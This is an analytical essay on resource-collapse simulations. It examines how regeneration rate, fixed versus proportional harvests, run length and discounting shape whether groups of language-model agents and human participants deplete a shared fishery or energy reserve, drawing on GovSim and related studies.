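When g falls from 1.2 to 1.05, a lake under a fixed harvest of 20 tons lasts 5.6 rounds instead of 9.8. If the harvest is instead set 10% above the yield, the same fall in g makes the lake last 49 rounds instead of 13. Slower growth can therefore cause or postpone collapse in the same lake, depending on how the harvest is set. An experimenter who lowers the growth rate needs to report how much the agents took as well as whether they survived. How agents respond to slower growth is an empirical question. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the regeneration rate of the energy reserve in their simulation.

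Demand is most likely to stay fixed when agents have needs to meet. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, each of five agents needs 7 tons a round, or 35 in total, and an agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. The fish double each round, but in two of the three environments the lake's capacity shrinks. At the original capacity of 100 tons, the lake can supply 50 tons a round, more than the agents need. At 65 tons, it can supply only 32.5. If all five agents kept taking 35, a full lake would be empty in the fourth round. In the harshest environment, capacity falls to 56 tons and the yield to 28, and the same harvest would empty a full lake in the third round. No agreement about sharing the fish can make up the shortfall, so the agents have to live on savings, reduce what they need or lose members.

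Users can also take a constant share of the stock, so the catch shrinks as the stock does. In GovSim's lake, taking 55% of the fish each month instead of the sustainable 50% leaves 45%, which doubles to 90% of the previous stock. The first month's catch is 55 tons, the same as the fixed catch that emptied the lake in month 4. But a constant 55% share leaves about 28 tons after 12 months, and the stock takes 29 months to fall below GovSim's 5-ton threshold. So a group that recalculates its catch from the current stock can overharvest by the same proportion every month and still pass the 12-month test.

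Ecologists call these two policies fixed-quota and fixed-effort harvesting. A textbook exercise, *Harvest Models* (2020), compares them in a logistic population with a capacity of 2,000 animals and a growth rate of 0.5, where both policies can take the maximum sustainable yield of 250. *Answers to Exercise 29* (2020), its answer sheet, lowers the growth rate to 0.4. The population under the fixed quota then goes extinct, while the one under fixed effort settles at a smaller size with a catch of about 187. At a growth rate of 0.2, the fixed-effort population also heads toward extinction, because harvesting removes 25% of it each period and it can never grow by more than 20%. The spreadsheet stops after 50 periods, while the population is still declining, so checking only whether any animals remain would miss the collapse.

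Random variation in growth widens the gap between constant-quota and constant-effort policies. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture, simulated 2,000 fisheries under each policy for 100 years, with good and bad breeding years. Both policies aimed at the maximum sustainable yield, but 68.5% of the fisheries collapsed under the constant quota and none under constant effort. After a bad year, a constant quota takes more than the reduced stock can replace, while constant effort takes a fixed share of the stock, so the catch falls and the fish have a chance to recover. GovSim has no random growth, but its agents' harvests vary, and one unusually large catch can have the same effect as a bad breeding year.

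### Recovery

Returning to the original sustainable harvest does not repair an overfished lake. Suppose the fishermen take 55 tons in month 1, notice that the stock has grown back to only 90, and return to taking 50. That is still too much, because the sustainable yield of a lake with 90 tons is 45. The stock falls to 80, then 60, then 20, and the lake is empty in month 5, one month later than if they had kept taking 55. They would have to cut their harvest to 45 tons to stop the decline, and below that to let the lake refill.

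*Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019) describes a stronger version of this problem. In its model, the population collapses when harvesting pressure rises above one threshold and recovers only when the pressure falls below a second, lower threshold. Under capped multiplication, by contrast, any stock still larger than the collapse threshold will grow back if fishing stops.

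Recovery time depends on the growth factor, g. Without fishing, a stock of 20 tons takes ln(5)/ln(g) rounds to grow fivefold and fill the lake. At g = 2, it grows from 20 to 40 to 80 to 100 tons in three rounds. Recovery takes 9 rounds at g = 1.2 and 33 at g = 1.05. A GovSim group that agreed to stop fishing at 20 tons could therefore repair all the damage in three rounds. The group that overfished its slow lake for 12 rounds would need to stop fishing for almost three times that long.

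Slow growth leaves more time to notice a decline. Hughes, Linares and colleagues point out in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* that many ecosystems change slowly after they pass a tipping point. People easily miss or deny such changes, but the slowness also gives them "borrowed time" in which to turn back. In the lake with g = 1.05 and twice the sustainable harvest, that time is about 14 rounds, but recovery takes much longer if the group stops fishing late. If it stops after 6 rounds, 66 tons remain and the lake refills in 9 rounds. If it stops after 12, refilling takes 33. A group that waits for clear evidence of decline may still save the stock, but it must then go without fish for much longer.

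### The logistic law

These collapse times depend on the growth law. *Stability analysis and optimal control of the logistic equation* (2024) derives what happens when a constant quota exceeds the logistic maximum of rK/4. No stock level exists at which growth can balance the harvest, so the stock falls all the way to zero. In the smooth version of the law, a full lake that loses (1 + e) times rK/4 per unit of time lasts

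t = (4 / (r√e)) × arctan(1/√e)

At a 10% overharvest, a full logistic lake takes about 16/r to collapse, compared with 2.4/ln(g) under capped multiplication. One reason for the difference is that the full lake holds twice the stock at which growth peaks, so the group can fish down the surplus first. The other is that the decline nearly stops around half capacity, where the harvest removes only slightly more than grows back, before it speeds up again.

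Mathematicians call this slow passage a ghost, because the stock lingers where a stable level would have been if the harvest had been a little smaller. *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) derives an inverse square-root law for the delay in populations that change in steps, as simulated stocks do. Under that law, cutting the excess to a quarter roughly doubles the delay. *A Model of Mass Extinction Accounting for Species's Differential Evolutionary Response* (2022), which models plankton under climate change, notes that a population in such a phase can look steady while heading for extinction.

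The effect is large enough to reverse the result of a 12-round test. Suppose a lake follows logistic growth with K = 100 and r = 1, and each round the group harvests before the fish regrow. The lake can supply 25 tons a round, but the group takes 27.5.

| Start of round | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (tons) | 100 | 81 | 71 | 55 | 47 | 36 | 16 |

A 10% overharvest empties the lake of fish in round 16. The lake loses about 2.6 tons a round through the middle of the run and still holds 55 tons after round 12. Under capped doubling, with fish that breed just as fast when scarce, the same overharvest empties it in month 4.

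The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* uses this logistic law and this order of events, so GovSim's collapse times don't apply to it. Its agents get a warning when the stock falls below 40% of capacity, and a stronger one below 20%. In the example above, the first warning would arrive at the start of round 15, one round before the lake runs out. To stop the decline then, the group would have to cut its catch from 27.5 tons to about 16. With the same warnings under capped doubling, the fishermen who take 55 tons would get their first one in month 4, when the lake already holds less than their usual harvest.

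The contrast between fixed and scaled harvests holds under either law. When the harvest is a given percentage above the maximum yield, a logistic lake also lasts longer if r is small, in proportion to 1/r. With a fixed harvest in tons, slower growth leaves less fish after every round, so it cannot make an overharvested lake last longer.

### When one harvest takes everything

All the formulas assume that the group takes the same amount or the same share every round. Many groups in GovSim instead took all the fish in the lake in month 1. No growth rate can save a stock in that case, because nothing remains to multiply. With a harvest of 100 tons, the capped formula gives t = 1 for every g. In Borah's game with a king, the GPT-4o-mini king took on average 96% of what the other three agents had left, and every run ended with a survival time of one round, although the pool would have doubled.

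The stock in Willis and colleagues' commons game can also collapse in one round. A restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock, and a greedy player takes the full share. If everyone is greedy in the first round, the stock falls to zero and never recovers. If only half the players are greedy in every round, about 4.5% of the stock remains after nine rounds under the game's growth law, and the stock keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Under GovSim's threshold, that would count as a collapse in round nine.

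A group can also harvest sustainably for many rounds and then lose everything in one. *Theory of Scene* ran GovSim for up to 120 rounds with its own prompting method. Half of its runs had ended by round 12 in the pasture scenario and by round 28 in the pollution scenario. The agents ordinarily took almost exactly the sustainable half of the pool, but in the round that caused the collapse they divided the whole pool, rather than half of it, by the number of agents.

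Such a group's survival time depends on how often the agents get the division wrong. If the chance of this mistake is the same in every round, losing half the runs by round 12 implies a risk of about 5.6% a round, and losing half by round 28 implies about 2.5%. Changing the growth factor would not change those times unless it also changed how often the agents made the mistake. The stock level doesn't predict the collapse either, since the stock can be full at the start of the round in which the agents empty it.

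## What happens when only the regeneration rate changes?

A stock that grows more slowly need not collapse if agents respond by taking less. In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether language models do this. They lowered the refill rate of the shared energy reserve and kept the agents' needs constant.

### How the energy reserve works

The four agents play prosumers, households or businesses that both generate and use electricity. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can do without. Each agent is therefore 2.75 kWh short of its full night-time need, and the group is 11 kWh short.

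During the day, an agent divides its surplus between its own battery and the reserve. At night, it switches off as much of its 3 kWh of flexible demand as it chooses, then uses its battery, and then requests energy from the reserve. If the requests total more than the reserve holds, every agent gets the same fraction of its request. The electricity grid supplies any energy still missing, at a high cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this fallback energy.

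The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full, where it grows fastest. Its capacity shrinks slightly with use during a run, and shrinks faster when the reserve is left below 30% of capacity.

The prompt gives each agent the goal of keeping its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasts. It warns that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers future capacity for everyone, but it doesn't ask the agents to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds, but they see how much energy the reserve will gain that day from its renewable source. In the slowest-growing condition, this starts at 9.17 kWh, or 2.29 kWh for each of the four agents. An agent that compared this share with its own shortfall of 2.75 kWh could have worked out that the group was about to take too much.

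Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite from Google and Grok-4.3 from xAI. The same model played all four agents in a run, and each model had ten runs per condition.

### The decline begins when demand exceeds the yield

Demand stayed at 11 kWh a round while the regeneration rate r fell from 0.917 to 0.611. The reserve's maximum sustainable yield therefore fell from 13.75 kWh to 9.17, and the demand-to-yield ratio rose from 0.8 to 1.2.

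To measure the damage, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated a reserve gap:

reserve gap = average over all rounds of max(0, B − S)/B

S is the energy left at the end of the night, and B is the reserve's best level, which is half its current capacity. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below B, and 1 if it is empty every night. The table shows the average gap for each model.

| Demand-to-yield ratio | r | Maximum sustainable yield (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
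|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 13.75 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.00 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could regenerate at least as much as they needed, and ran it down when it could not. For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. If the ratio made no difference, the chance of this result for a given model would be 1 in 184,756, because only one of the 184,756 ways to divide its 20 runs into two groups of ten puts all the larger gaps at 1.1. The first two rows also show that the prompt does not lead these models to drain every reserve they share.

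### When the shortage arrives

A reserve gap of 0.5 could mean that the reserve ended every night at half its best level, or that it was at its best level for 12 rounds and then empty for 12. The runs at a ratio of 1.2 were closer to the second pattern. The average reserve dropped below its best level between rounds 5 and 7, depending on the model, but took much longer to run out. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count a reserve as empty at 0.5 kWh or less. Of the 30 runs, 29 reached that point, first doing so in round 14.3 on average for Grok, 17.0 for Gemini and 19.8 for GPT. An empty logistic reserve cannot regrow on its own, so only contributions from the agents could have revived it, and none of the groups revived theirs.

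Between 93% and 99% of the fallback energy came in rounds 13 to 24. A 12-round run, the length GovSim uses, would have shown the reserve falling but almost no shortage.

To see how much the agents held back, suppose all four store their whole surplus, switch nothing off, and request everything else they need from the reserve. Their batteries start with 2.5 kWh each, so the agents request only 1 kWh between them in round 1, then 11 kWh every night after that. With these requests, the study's equations, including the wear on the reserve, give the following results.

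| Demand-to-yield ratio | Falls below its best level | Empty | Reserve gap over 24 rounds | Grok-4.3's actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about round 26 | about round 50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | round 8 | round 20 | 0.36 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | round 5 | round 14 | 0.58 | 0.576 |

Grok's gaps match those of agents that never hold back. At a ratio of 1.2, its requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.11 times the maximum yield, the same as the calculated value. GPT's averaged 1.04 times, or about 6% less, and its reserve lasted more than five rounds longer. A small cut in requests makes the reserve last much longer here because demand is only slightly above what the reserve can replace.

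Gemini's agents requested the most, 1.48 times the maximum yield, but their reserve outlasted Grok's. They were probably depositing some of their daytime surplus in the reserve and withdrawing it at night, which raises requests without raising the net amount taken. High requests alone are therefore a poor sign of overuse in this simulation.

For unrestrained agents, stopping after 12 rounds would cut the measured gap from 0.58 to 0.18 at a ratio of 1.2, and from 0.36 to 0.04 at 1.1. In both cases the reserve would have met every request up to that point. Even at 1.2 it would hold about 11 kWh, so the group would count as surviving under a GovSim-style rule that ends the run at 5% of capacity.

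The calculation also casts some doubt on the result at a ratio of 1.0. The reserve can replace exactly 11 kWh a round when new, but wear soon reduces this amount. With unrestrained use, the reserve would fall below its best level about two rounds after the experiment ended. The boundary for sustainable use is therefore roughly 0.96.

### What restraint would have cost

At a ratio of 1.2, the group's shortfall exceeds the reserve's best yield by 1.83 kWh a night. The agents could have closed this gap if each had switched off just under half a kilowatt-hour of its flexible 3 kWh, or slightly more as the reserve shrank. Once the reserve is empty, each agent is short by the full 2.75 kWh every night.

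Grok's agents apparently made most of that larger cut anyway. Their reserve was empty for about the last ten rounds, when the group's shortfall would have been roughly 110 kWh, but they took only 28.4 kWh of fallback energy over the whole run. They must have covered the rest by switching off flexible load. Doing a little of this from the start would have prevented the problem. Fallback energy therefore understates what the agents lost.

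### Fast renewal and more reasoning

In the main conditions, a higher ratio always came with slower growth, so either could have caused the depletion. To separate them, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran another condition with r at 0.90 and group demand at 16.2 kWh. The reserve could replace up to 13.5 kWh a round, but the ratio was still 1.2.

All three models depleted this fast-growing reserve too. The gaps were 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok, all larger than at the same ratio with slow growth. By contrast, the gap was zero for every model in the condition at the top of the first table, where r was 0.917. The two reserves grow at nearly the same rate, so the difference in outcome comes from the higher demand on this one.

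Fast growth made the depletion worse because, at the same ratio, a faster-growing stock runs out sooner. Unrestrained agents would empty the fast-growing reserve in round 10 and the slow-growing one in round 14. Both runs last 24 rounds, so the fast-growing reserve is empty for more of them.

In a second control, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether the models just needed more reasoning. They repeated the slow-growing condition at a ratio of 1.2 with reasoning effort set to high instead of low. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini's result shows that at least one of these models could do much better without any communication, though its average reserve still fell below the best level before the run ended.

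### Could the agents have avoided it?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with two calculated benchmarks. In the first, a social planner chooses one policy for all four agents to give the group the best electricity service over time. In the second, called open access, each agent considers only its own service and takes the others' behavior as given. The calculation searches for a set of policies where no agent could do noticeably better by changing its policy alone. Both benchmarks treat a kilowatt-hour of fallback as twice as bad as a kilowatt-hour switched off, and neither rewards keeping the reserve full.

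The results depend on a discount factor, which is the weight given to service one round later relative to service now. Service 13 rounds later counts about half as much as service now with a factor of 0.95, and about a quarter as much with 0.90. At 0.95, the planner keeps the reserve at or above its best level in all four main conditions, so the agents could have avoided the depletion. Selfish agents also keep it there at 0.95, but not when the factor is lower. The table gives the open-access reserve gap.

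| Condition | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1, slow growth | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.2, slow growth | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.2, fast growth | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two slow-growing conditions, GPT's gaps fall between those for 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's fall between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's are close to those for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimizers. They also conclude that self-interest alone does not explain the depletion, because patient selfish agents would have kept the reserve.

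They do not infer that the models contain any such discount factor. Poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The benchmarks are also limited because they consider only policies that stay the same throughout and assume an unlimited number of rounds, while the models played 24.

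At a discount factor of 0.90, the open-access gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 are the same as those calculated for unrestrained agents. Grok's match with 0.90 therefore fits any model that requests all it needs without considering later rounds, and isn't evidence for that particular value. Under fast growth, selfish agents with a factor of 0.90 would leave a gap of only 0.193, but the models' gaps were 0.630 or more. The same group thus looks mildly impatient in one condition and far more impatient in another, so its discount factor can't be a stable trait. A simpler explanation is that Grok's agents met their own needs each night in every condition, and that GPT's and Gemini's did much the same with some restraint.

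### When people face slower growth

The energy study holds the agents' needs constant. People who can freely choose how much to take might respond to slow growth by taking less, or by taking a share before the resource runs out.

Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh (2004), in *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment*, tested this with 144 people they recruited at the University of Bonn. Three people formed a generation. Each chose an effort from 1 to 8 without talking to the others, was paid, and left, and the remaining stock passed to three new people. A generation earns most if each member chooses 3, but members who look after only themselves settle on 6. The next generation's stock is

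next stock = current stock × (growth factor − total effort/24)

The growth factor was 1.875 in the fast-growth treatment and 1.25 in the slow-growth treatment. If all three people choose 6, for a total of 18, the stock grows by 12.5% under fast growth but halves under slow growth. The stock stays level if each person chooses 7 under fast growth, but only 2 under slow growth.

People chose an average effort of 5.42 under slow growth and 4.38 under fast growth, although Fischer and colleagues had expected the most restraint under slow growth. The average was 5.27 in a third treatment, in which every generation started with the same stock regardless of what the previous one did. People who knew they could ruin a slow-growing stock for later generations were therefore no more careful than people whose choices could not affect later generations.

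The stock began at 9.15 German marks in every chain. By the fourth generation it had risen to between 19.73 and 22.92 marks under fast growth and fallen to between 1.11 and 1.92 under slow growth. Most of the fall came from the growth rate itself. If the slow-growth groups had chosen the same average effort as the fast-growth groups, about 3.2 marks would have reached the fourth generation, compared with 1.7 at their own average effort.

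Fischer and colleagues also paid people to guess what the other two would do. Under slow growth, people expected an average effort of about 4.25 from each of the others but chose 5.42 themselves. Almost two-thirds chose a higher effort than they expected from the others. They seem to have hoped that the danger would make everyone else hold back. Fischer and colleagues mention that the decision sheet may also have made the stock look lost already, because it listed the change in the stock for each combination of choices, and most of these numbers were negative under slow growth.

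A later online experiment with 746 people found the opposite response. Kieslich and Rüdiger (2017), in *The influence of resource growth rates on cooperation in intergenerational dilemmas*, had one person at a time take money from a pool, multiplied what was left by 1.25, 2 or 5, and passed it on. People took a smaller percentage from slower-growing pools, especially if they scored high on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes fairness towards people one could exploit. Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Fischer and colleagues put three people in each generation, so a participant could leave the restraint to the others, which wasn't possible when each person decided alone. Kieslich and Rüdiger also paid out the decisions of only two randomly chosen participants, so generosity was unlikely to cost a participant any money.

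Taking less from a slow-growing pool may still not be enough to sustain it. When the remainder multiplies by 5, a person can take 80% and leave the next person as much as before. When it multiplies by 1.25, the sustainable share is only 20%.

In both experiments, the people who took too much did not bear the consequences, whereas the energy agents had to depend on the reserve they left. *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) studies a repeated game in which today's extraction affects tomorrow's stock. In the model, even self-interested users preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough, but they deplete it if regrowth is slower. In the laboratory, favorable growth was necessary but not sufficient to preserve the resource.

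A group's success also depended on its members. Before the game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how willing each person was to follow a rule at a cost to themselves. In their 2013 working paper of the same title, grouping people by this willingness made it easier to manage the resource. In the energy study, by contrast, every group of models succeeded or nearly succeeded once the reserve could cover its needs. But the energy agents had no use for more than 11 kWh a night, while people playing for money can always use more, however fast the resource grows.

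### Growth or demand relative to growth?

The demand-to-yield ratio is a better guide than the growth rate (r) to whether a stock will last. At an r of about 0.9, the energy reserve survived or emptied depending on demand. The growth rate still matters because it helps to set the yield and determines how quickly the stock runs out once demand exceeds that yield. It can also change how much people choose to take, though the direction of this effect differs between experiments.

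An experimenter can raise the ratio without changing the growth rate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* does this by shrinking the lake. Its five agents need 0.7 times what the largest lake can supply and 1.25 times what the smallest can. The middle lake leaves them no slack, so its ratio is about 1. These ratios are close to those in the energy study, but a ratio above 1 is much harder on the fishing agents, because a fishing agent that can't cover its needs drops out, while an energy agent can switch off 3 of its 10 kWh and carry on. A ratio of 1.2 tests restraint when needs are flexible, but when needs are rigid, no amount of restraint can keep the whole group going for long.

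GovSim sets no such needs, so its ratio depends on how much the agents decide to ask for. When the lake is full, the ratio is 2 if five agents each ask for 20 tons and 1 if they each ask for 10. Lowering GovSim's growth factor would therefore test both how much the lake can supply and whether the agents notice and ask for less.

Few other language-model simulations isolate the growth rate. Gupta and colleagues include slow (r = 0.2) and fast (r = 0.6) growth settings, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) draws a random growth factor between 1 and 3 each round, but both studies focus on how groups govern themselves.

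*MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) simulates a pasture where three agents add or remove cows each round. In preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek R1, the timing of collapse depended on how much the agents remembered, whether they could communicate, and the model's post-training. Tuoti's description reports no comparison of grass regrowth rates. Such a comparison would be useful because the agents choose their own herd sizes. If they kept smaller herds on slow-growing grass, the demand-to-yield ratio could stay below 1 even as the yield fell.

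## Does a longer run change the verdict?

A longer run exposes slow declines. Most of the shortage in the 24-round energy study came after round 12, and a slow-growing lake can withstand heavy overfishing for more than 12 rounds. Run length also matters when the stock is not declining, because every extra round is another chance to make a ruinous mistake. If the agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to leave anything after it. Saving also benefits them only if the game lasts long enough for regrowth to make up for what they left unharvested.

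A run of 1,000 rounds gives the same result as a run of 12 for a group that empties its lake in month 1, as seven of the models in the 2024 GovSim study always did.

### Small risks over many rounds

If the chance of collapse is p in every round, the chance of lasting T rounds is (1 − p)ᵀ.

| Risk per round | Groups left after 12 rounds | After 24 | After 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
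| 1% | 89% | 79% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 0.2% |

A 12-round test with five runs could easily miss a risk of 1%, yet that risk ends 70% of runs by round 120.

GPT-4o survived 53.3% of its GovSim runs. A constant risk of collapse of a little over 5% a month would produce that figure, and fewer than one group in 500 would then reach month 120. This extrapolation works only if every group faces the same risk in every month. If the weak groups instead all fail in the first few months and the others have found a harvest they can repeat, the survival rate after 120 months would still be 53%.

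The results of Piatti and colleagues don't exactly fit either pattern. Five of Claude-3 Opus's eight failures came at the first harvest, all five in the pollution scenario, so much of its risk was in the first month. GPT-4o's seven failed runs lasted about six months on average, roughly what a constant risk would give, but none of them was in the fishery. In a longer run, the pasture and pollution groups would probably collapse first. The survival rate would then level off at about a third, if the fishery groups were really safe.

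Five runs that all last 12 months are weak evidence that a group is sustainable. A group with only a 55% chance of lasting 12 months would still survive all five runs about one time in 20. If its risk of collapse stayed constant, its chance of lasting 120 months would be about one in 400.

### GovSim over 120 rounds

The long runs in *Theory of Scene*, a paper from September 2026, test this more directly. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, shared the resource without communicating. Each copy received the current stock, all five copies' past catches and the length of the game.

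The experiment compared several ways of prompting the same model. The paper's own method asks each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the harvest. HypMinds has each agent form and test guesses about the others' strategies, and CFD has each agent reject any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention. The ordinary 12-round fishery lasted longest under these three methods, with 50 games played per method. The last two columns of the table show what those results would imply if the risk of collapse were the same in every round.

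| Prompting method | Mean rounds survived, out of 12 | Implied risk per round | Implied share left after 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Scene | 11.9 | 0.2% | 80% |
| CFD | 10.1 | 3.2% | 2% |
| HypMinds | 9.7 | 4.0% | 0.7% |

The 120-round fishery runs broadly agree with this. Groups using the paper's method finished the game with the lake still full, while the CFD and HypMinds groups lost theirs before the end. The 12-round test also ranked the paper's method first, but its lead of only about two rounds understated the difference.

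The paper's method did worse in the pasture and pollution scenarios. If the risk of collapse was constant, the long runs imply that it was about 5.6% a round for pasture and 2.5% for pollution. At those rates, groups would survive an average of 8.9 and 10.5 rounds in a 12-round game. The measured averages were 8.6 and 10.1, well within the margin of error, so the risk may have been fairly steady. About 0.1% of the pasture groups and 5% of the pollution groups would last 120 rounds at the same rates.

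The mistake behind these collapses is dividing the whole pool among the agents instead of the sustainable half. If one of the five agents makes this mistake when the pool is full, it takes 20 units instead of 10, and the remaining 40 double to 80. If four agents make it, 10 units are left and double to 20. The pool empties only if all five make it in the same round.

If the five agents made the mistake independently, each would have to make it in about 56% of rounds to produce the pasture's collapse rate. Ordinary harvests would then be far too large, but they were almost exactly sustainable. The agents were copies of one model with nearly identical prompts, and they apparently tended to make the mistake in the same rounds. A group of different models might be safer, because one model's mistake would leave some of the resource for the others to conserve.

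The prompt also affects how often agents make this mistake. When the experimenters removed the question of whether all agents were drawing on the same resource, agents divided the full pool more often, and average survival across the three scenarios fell from 10.2 rounds to 7.0.

### A known last round

Fish that remain after the last round are worth nothing to the agents. A group that knows its GovSim run will last 12 months does best by taking 50 tons a month for 11 months and all 100 in the twelfth. That gives 650 tons, compared with 600 from taking 50 every month. In a 120-month run, emptying the lake at the end adds less than 1% to the total catch.

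For selfish agents, a known end can undo restraint much earlier. In month 12, all five try to take everything, and each gets a fifth of the lake on average. If one of them leaves a ton in the water in month 11, it becomes two tons, but that agent can expect to get only 0.4 of a ton back, so taking the ton at once is better. All five therefore empty the lake in month 11, which leaves no reason to save in month 10, and so on back to month 1. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it predicts an immediate collapse whether the agents expect 12 rounds or 120. A lone fisherman would save until the last month, because he would keep both tons.

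GovSim's prompt tells agents to optimize their income "over many months" without giving an end date, which avoids the problem of agents taking extra in a known final month. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also hide the length of their energy runs. The GovSim catches show no sign that the agents guessed the date. When Piatti and colleagues added the universalization sentence, GPT-4's fishermen each caught exactly 120 tons in every run, so they took nothing extra in month 12.

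The agents in *Theory of Scene* knew the end date but did not behave as backward induction predicts. With the paper's method, they kept the lake full through a long game and emptied it only at the end. *Theory of Scene* calls exhausting the resource in the final rounds optimal. For the group as a whole, this is optimal only in the very last round, because emptying the lake one round early loses the group 50 tons.

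If a study records only whether the stock survived, a planned harvest of everything in the final round looks like a collapse. GovSim's scoring, by contrast, can hide such a harvest. A lake that the agents empty in month 1 gets a survival time of one month, so a lake that they empty in month 12 gets 12, the same as one that is still full. To distinguish a final harvest from a failure, a study needs to report when the stock ran out and how large it was just before.

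In other games, models respond to a last round in different ways. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a collective-risk game in which a group must raise 120 units over ten rounds, or 12 a round, to avert a disaster. Qwen3-235B often paid nothing in the final round, apparently because the game was ending rather than because of how much the fund held. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped paying mostly when the group had already reached the target. Groups of six copies of one model often missed the target when they were ahead of schedule but reached it when they were exactly on schedule. It seems that when there was a little slack, each copy left the remaining payments to the others. A shortfall in the last round can therefore come from poor coordination as well as greed.

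To measure the effect of a known end in a commons, an experimenter would need to change only what the agents know about when it ends. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) includes prompts that vary this knowledge in a public goods game. One tells four players that they will play 10 rounds, and the other gives an 80% probability that the game continues after each round. But the second game lasts only five rounds on average, so the prompts differ in expected length as well as certainty. A continuation probability of 90% would raise the expected length to 10 rounds.

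### How patience depends on growth

An agent also has to value later rounds enough to leave fish for them, and the discount factor δ measures how much it values them. If a lone owner leaves one ton of fish in a lake that has room for more, it grows to g tons by the next round, which are worth δg tons today. Leaving the ton is better than catching it if δ is greater than 1/g. That threshold is 0.5 at g = 2 but about 0.95 at g = 1.05, so the owner has to be much more patient when the stock grows slowly.

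The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973) that even a sole owner can maximize profit by wiping out a population, if it grows slowly enough compared with the owner's discount rate and the last animals are still worth more than they cost to catch. Private ownership therefore removes the competition Hardin described but doesn't make an impatient owner conserve. Fishing costs nothing in GovSim, so the last fish are always worth more than they cost to catch.

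Sharing the lake makes saving fish much less attractive. If five users split next round's fish equally, a user who leaves a ton gets back only g/5 tons, or 0.4 tons at g = 2. With that return, even a perfectly patient user does better by taking the ton now if the others will take the rest.

The economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman found a milder result in *The Great Fish War* (1980). In their model, two countries fish the same stock, and each values the logarithm of its catch, so an extra ton matters far more to a country with a small catch. For example, if the stock is measured as a share of capacity, their growth law could make each year's stock the square root of what was left the year before. With a discount factor of 0.9, countries that plan together leave 45% of the fish each year, and the stock settles at 45% of capacity. If each plans alone, both figures fall to 29%. With five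 countries planning alone, the stock would settle at about 14%.

Competition shrinks this stock but never exhausts it. A country facing a tiny catch next year has a strong reason to save, and under the square-root law a very small stock multiplies very fast. GovSim has neither safeguard, because agents earn $1,000 for every ton, however many they already have, and a small stock can at most double.

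Repeated play can still restore restraint in GovSim if greed today costs enough fish later. Suppose each of the five takes 10 tons a month while the lake is full, and all of them grab what they can once it is not. An agent that breaks this arrangement does best by taking the 60 tons the others leave. An agent that keeps to it gets 10 tons a month, worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint pays at least as well if

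10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 5/6

For other growth factors, the same reasoning gives δ ≥ 5/(4 + g). The discount factor δ can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round, if agents value all rounds equally. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The table gives the average length needed to meet each threshold.

| Growth factor g | Lone owner: lowest δ | Average rounds needed | Five users: lowest δ | Average rounds needed |
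|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 0.96 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 0.98 | 51 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 21 | 0.99 | 101 |

If a game ends at random after 12 rounds on average, five selfish users have enough reason to preserve a lake at g = 2 or 1.5, but not at 1.2. An experimenter who lowers the growth rate and keeps the same expected run length may therefore leave selfish users without enough reason to hold back.

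Meeting the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Emptying the lake at once is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because nobody gains by holding back when the other four take everything. The threat to take whatever is left also works badly if agents make mistakes, since one accidental overharvest would cause the collapse. A milder response, such as a lower limit for a month or two, would deter less but would give the group a chance to recover.

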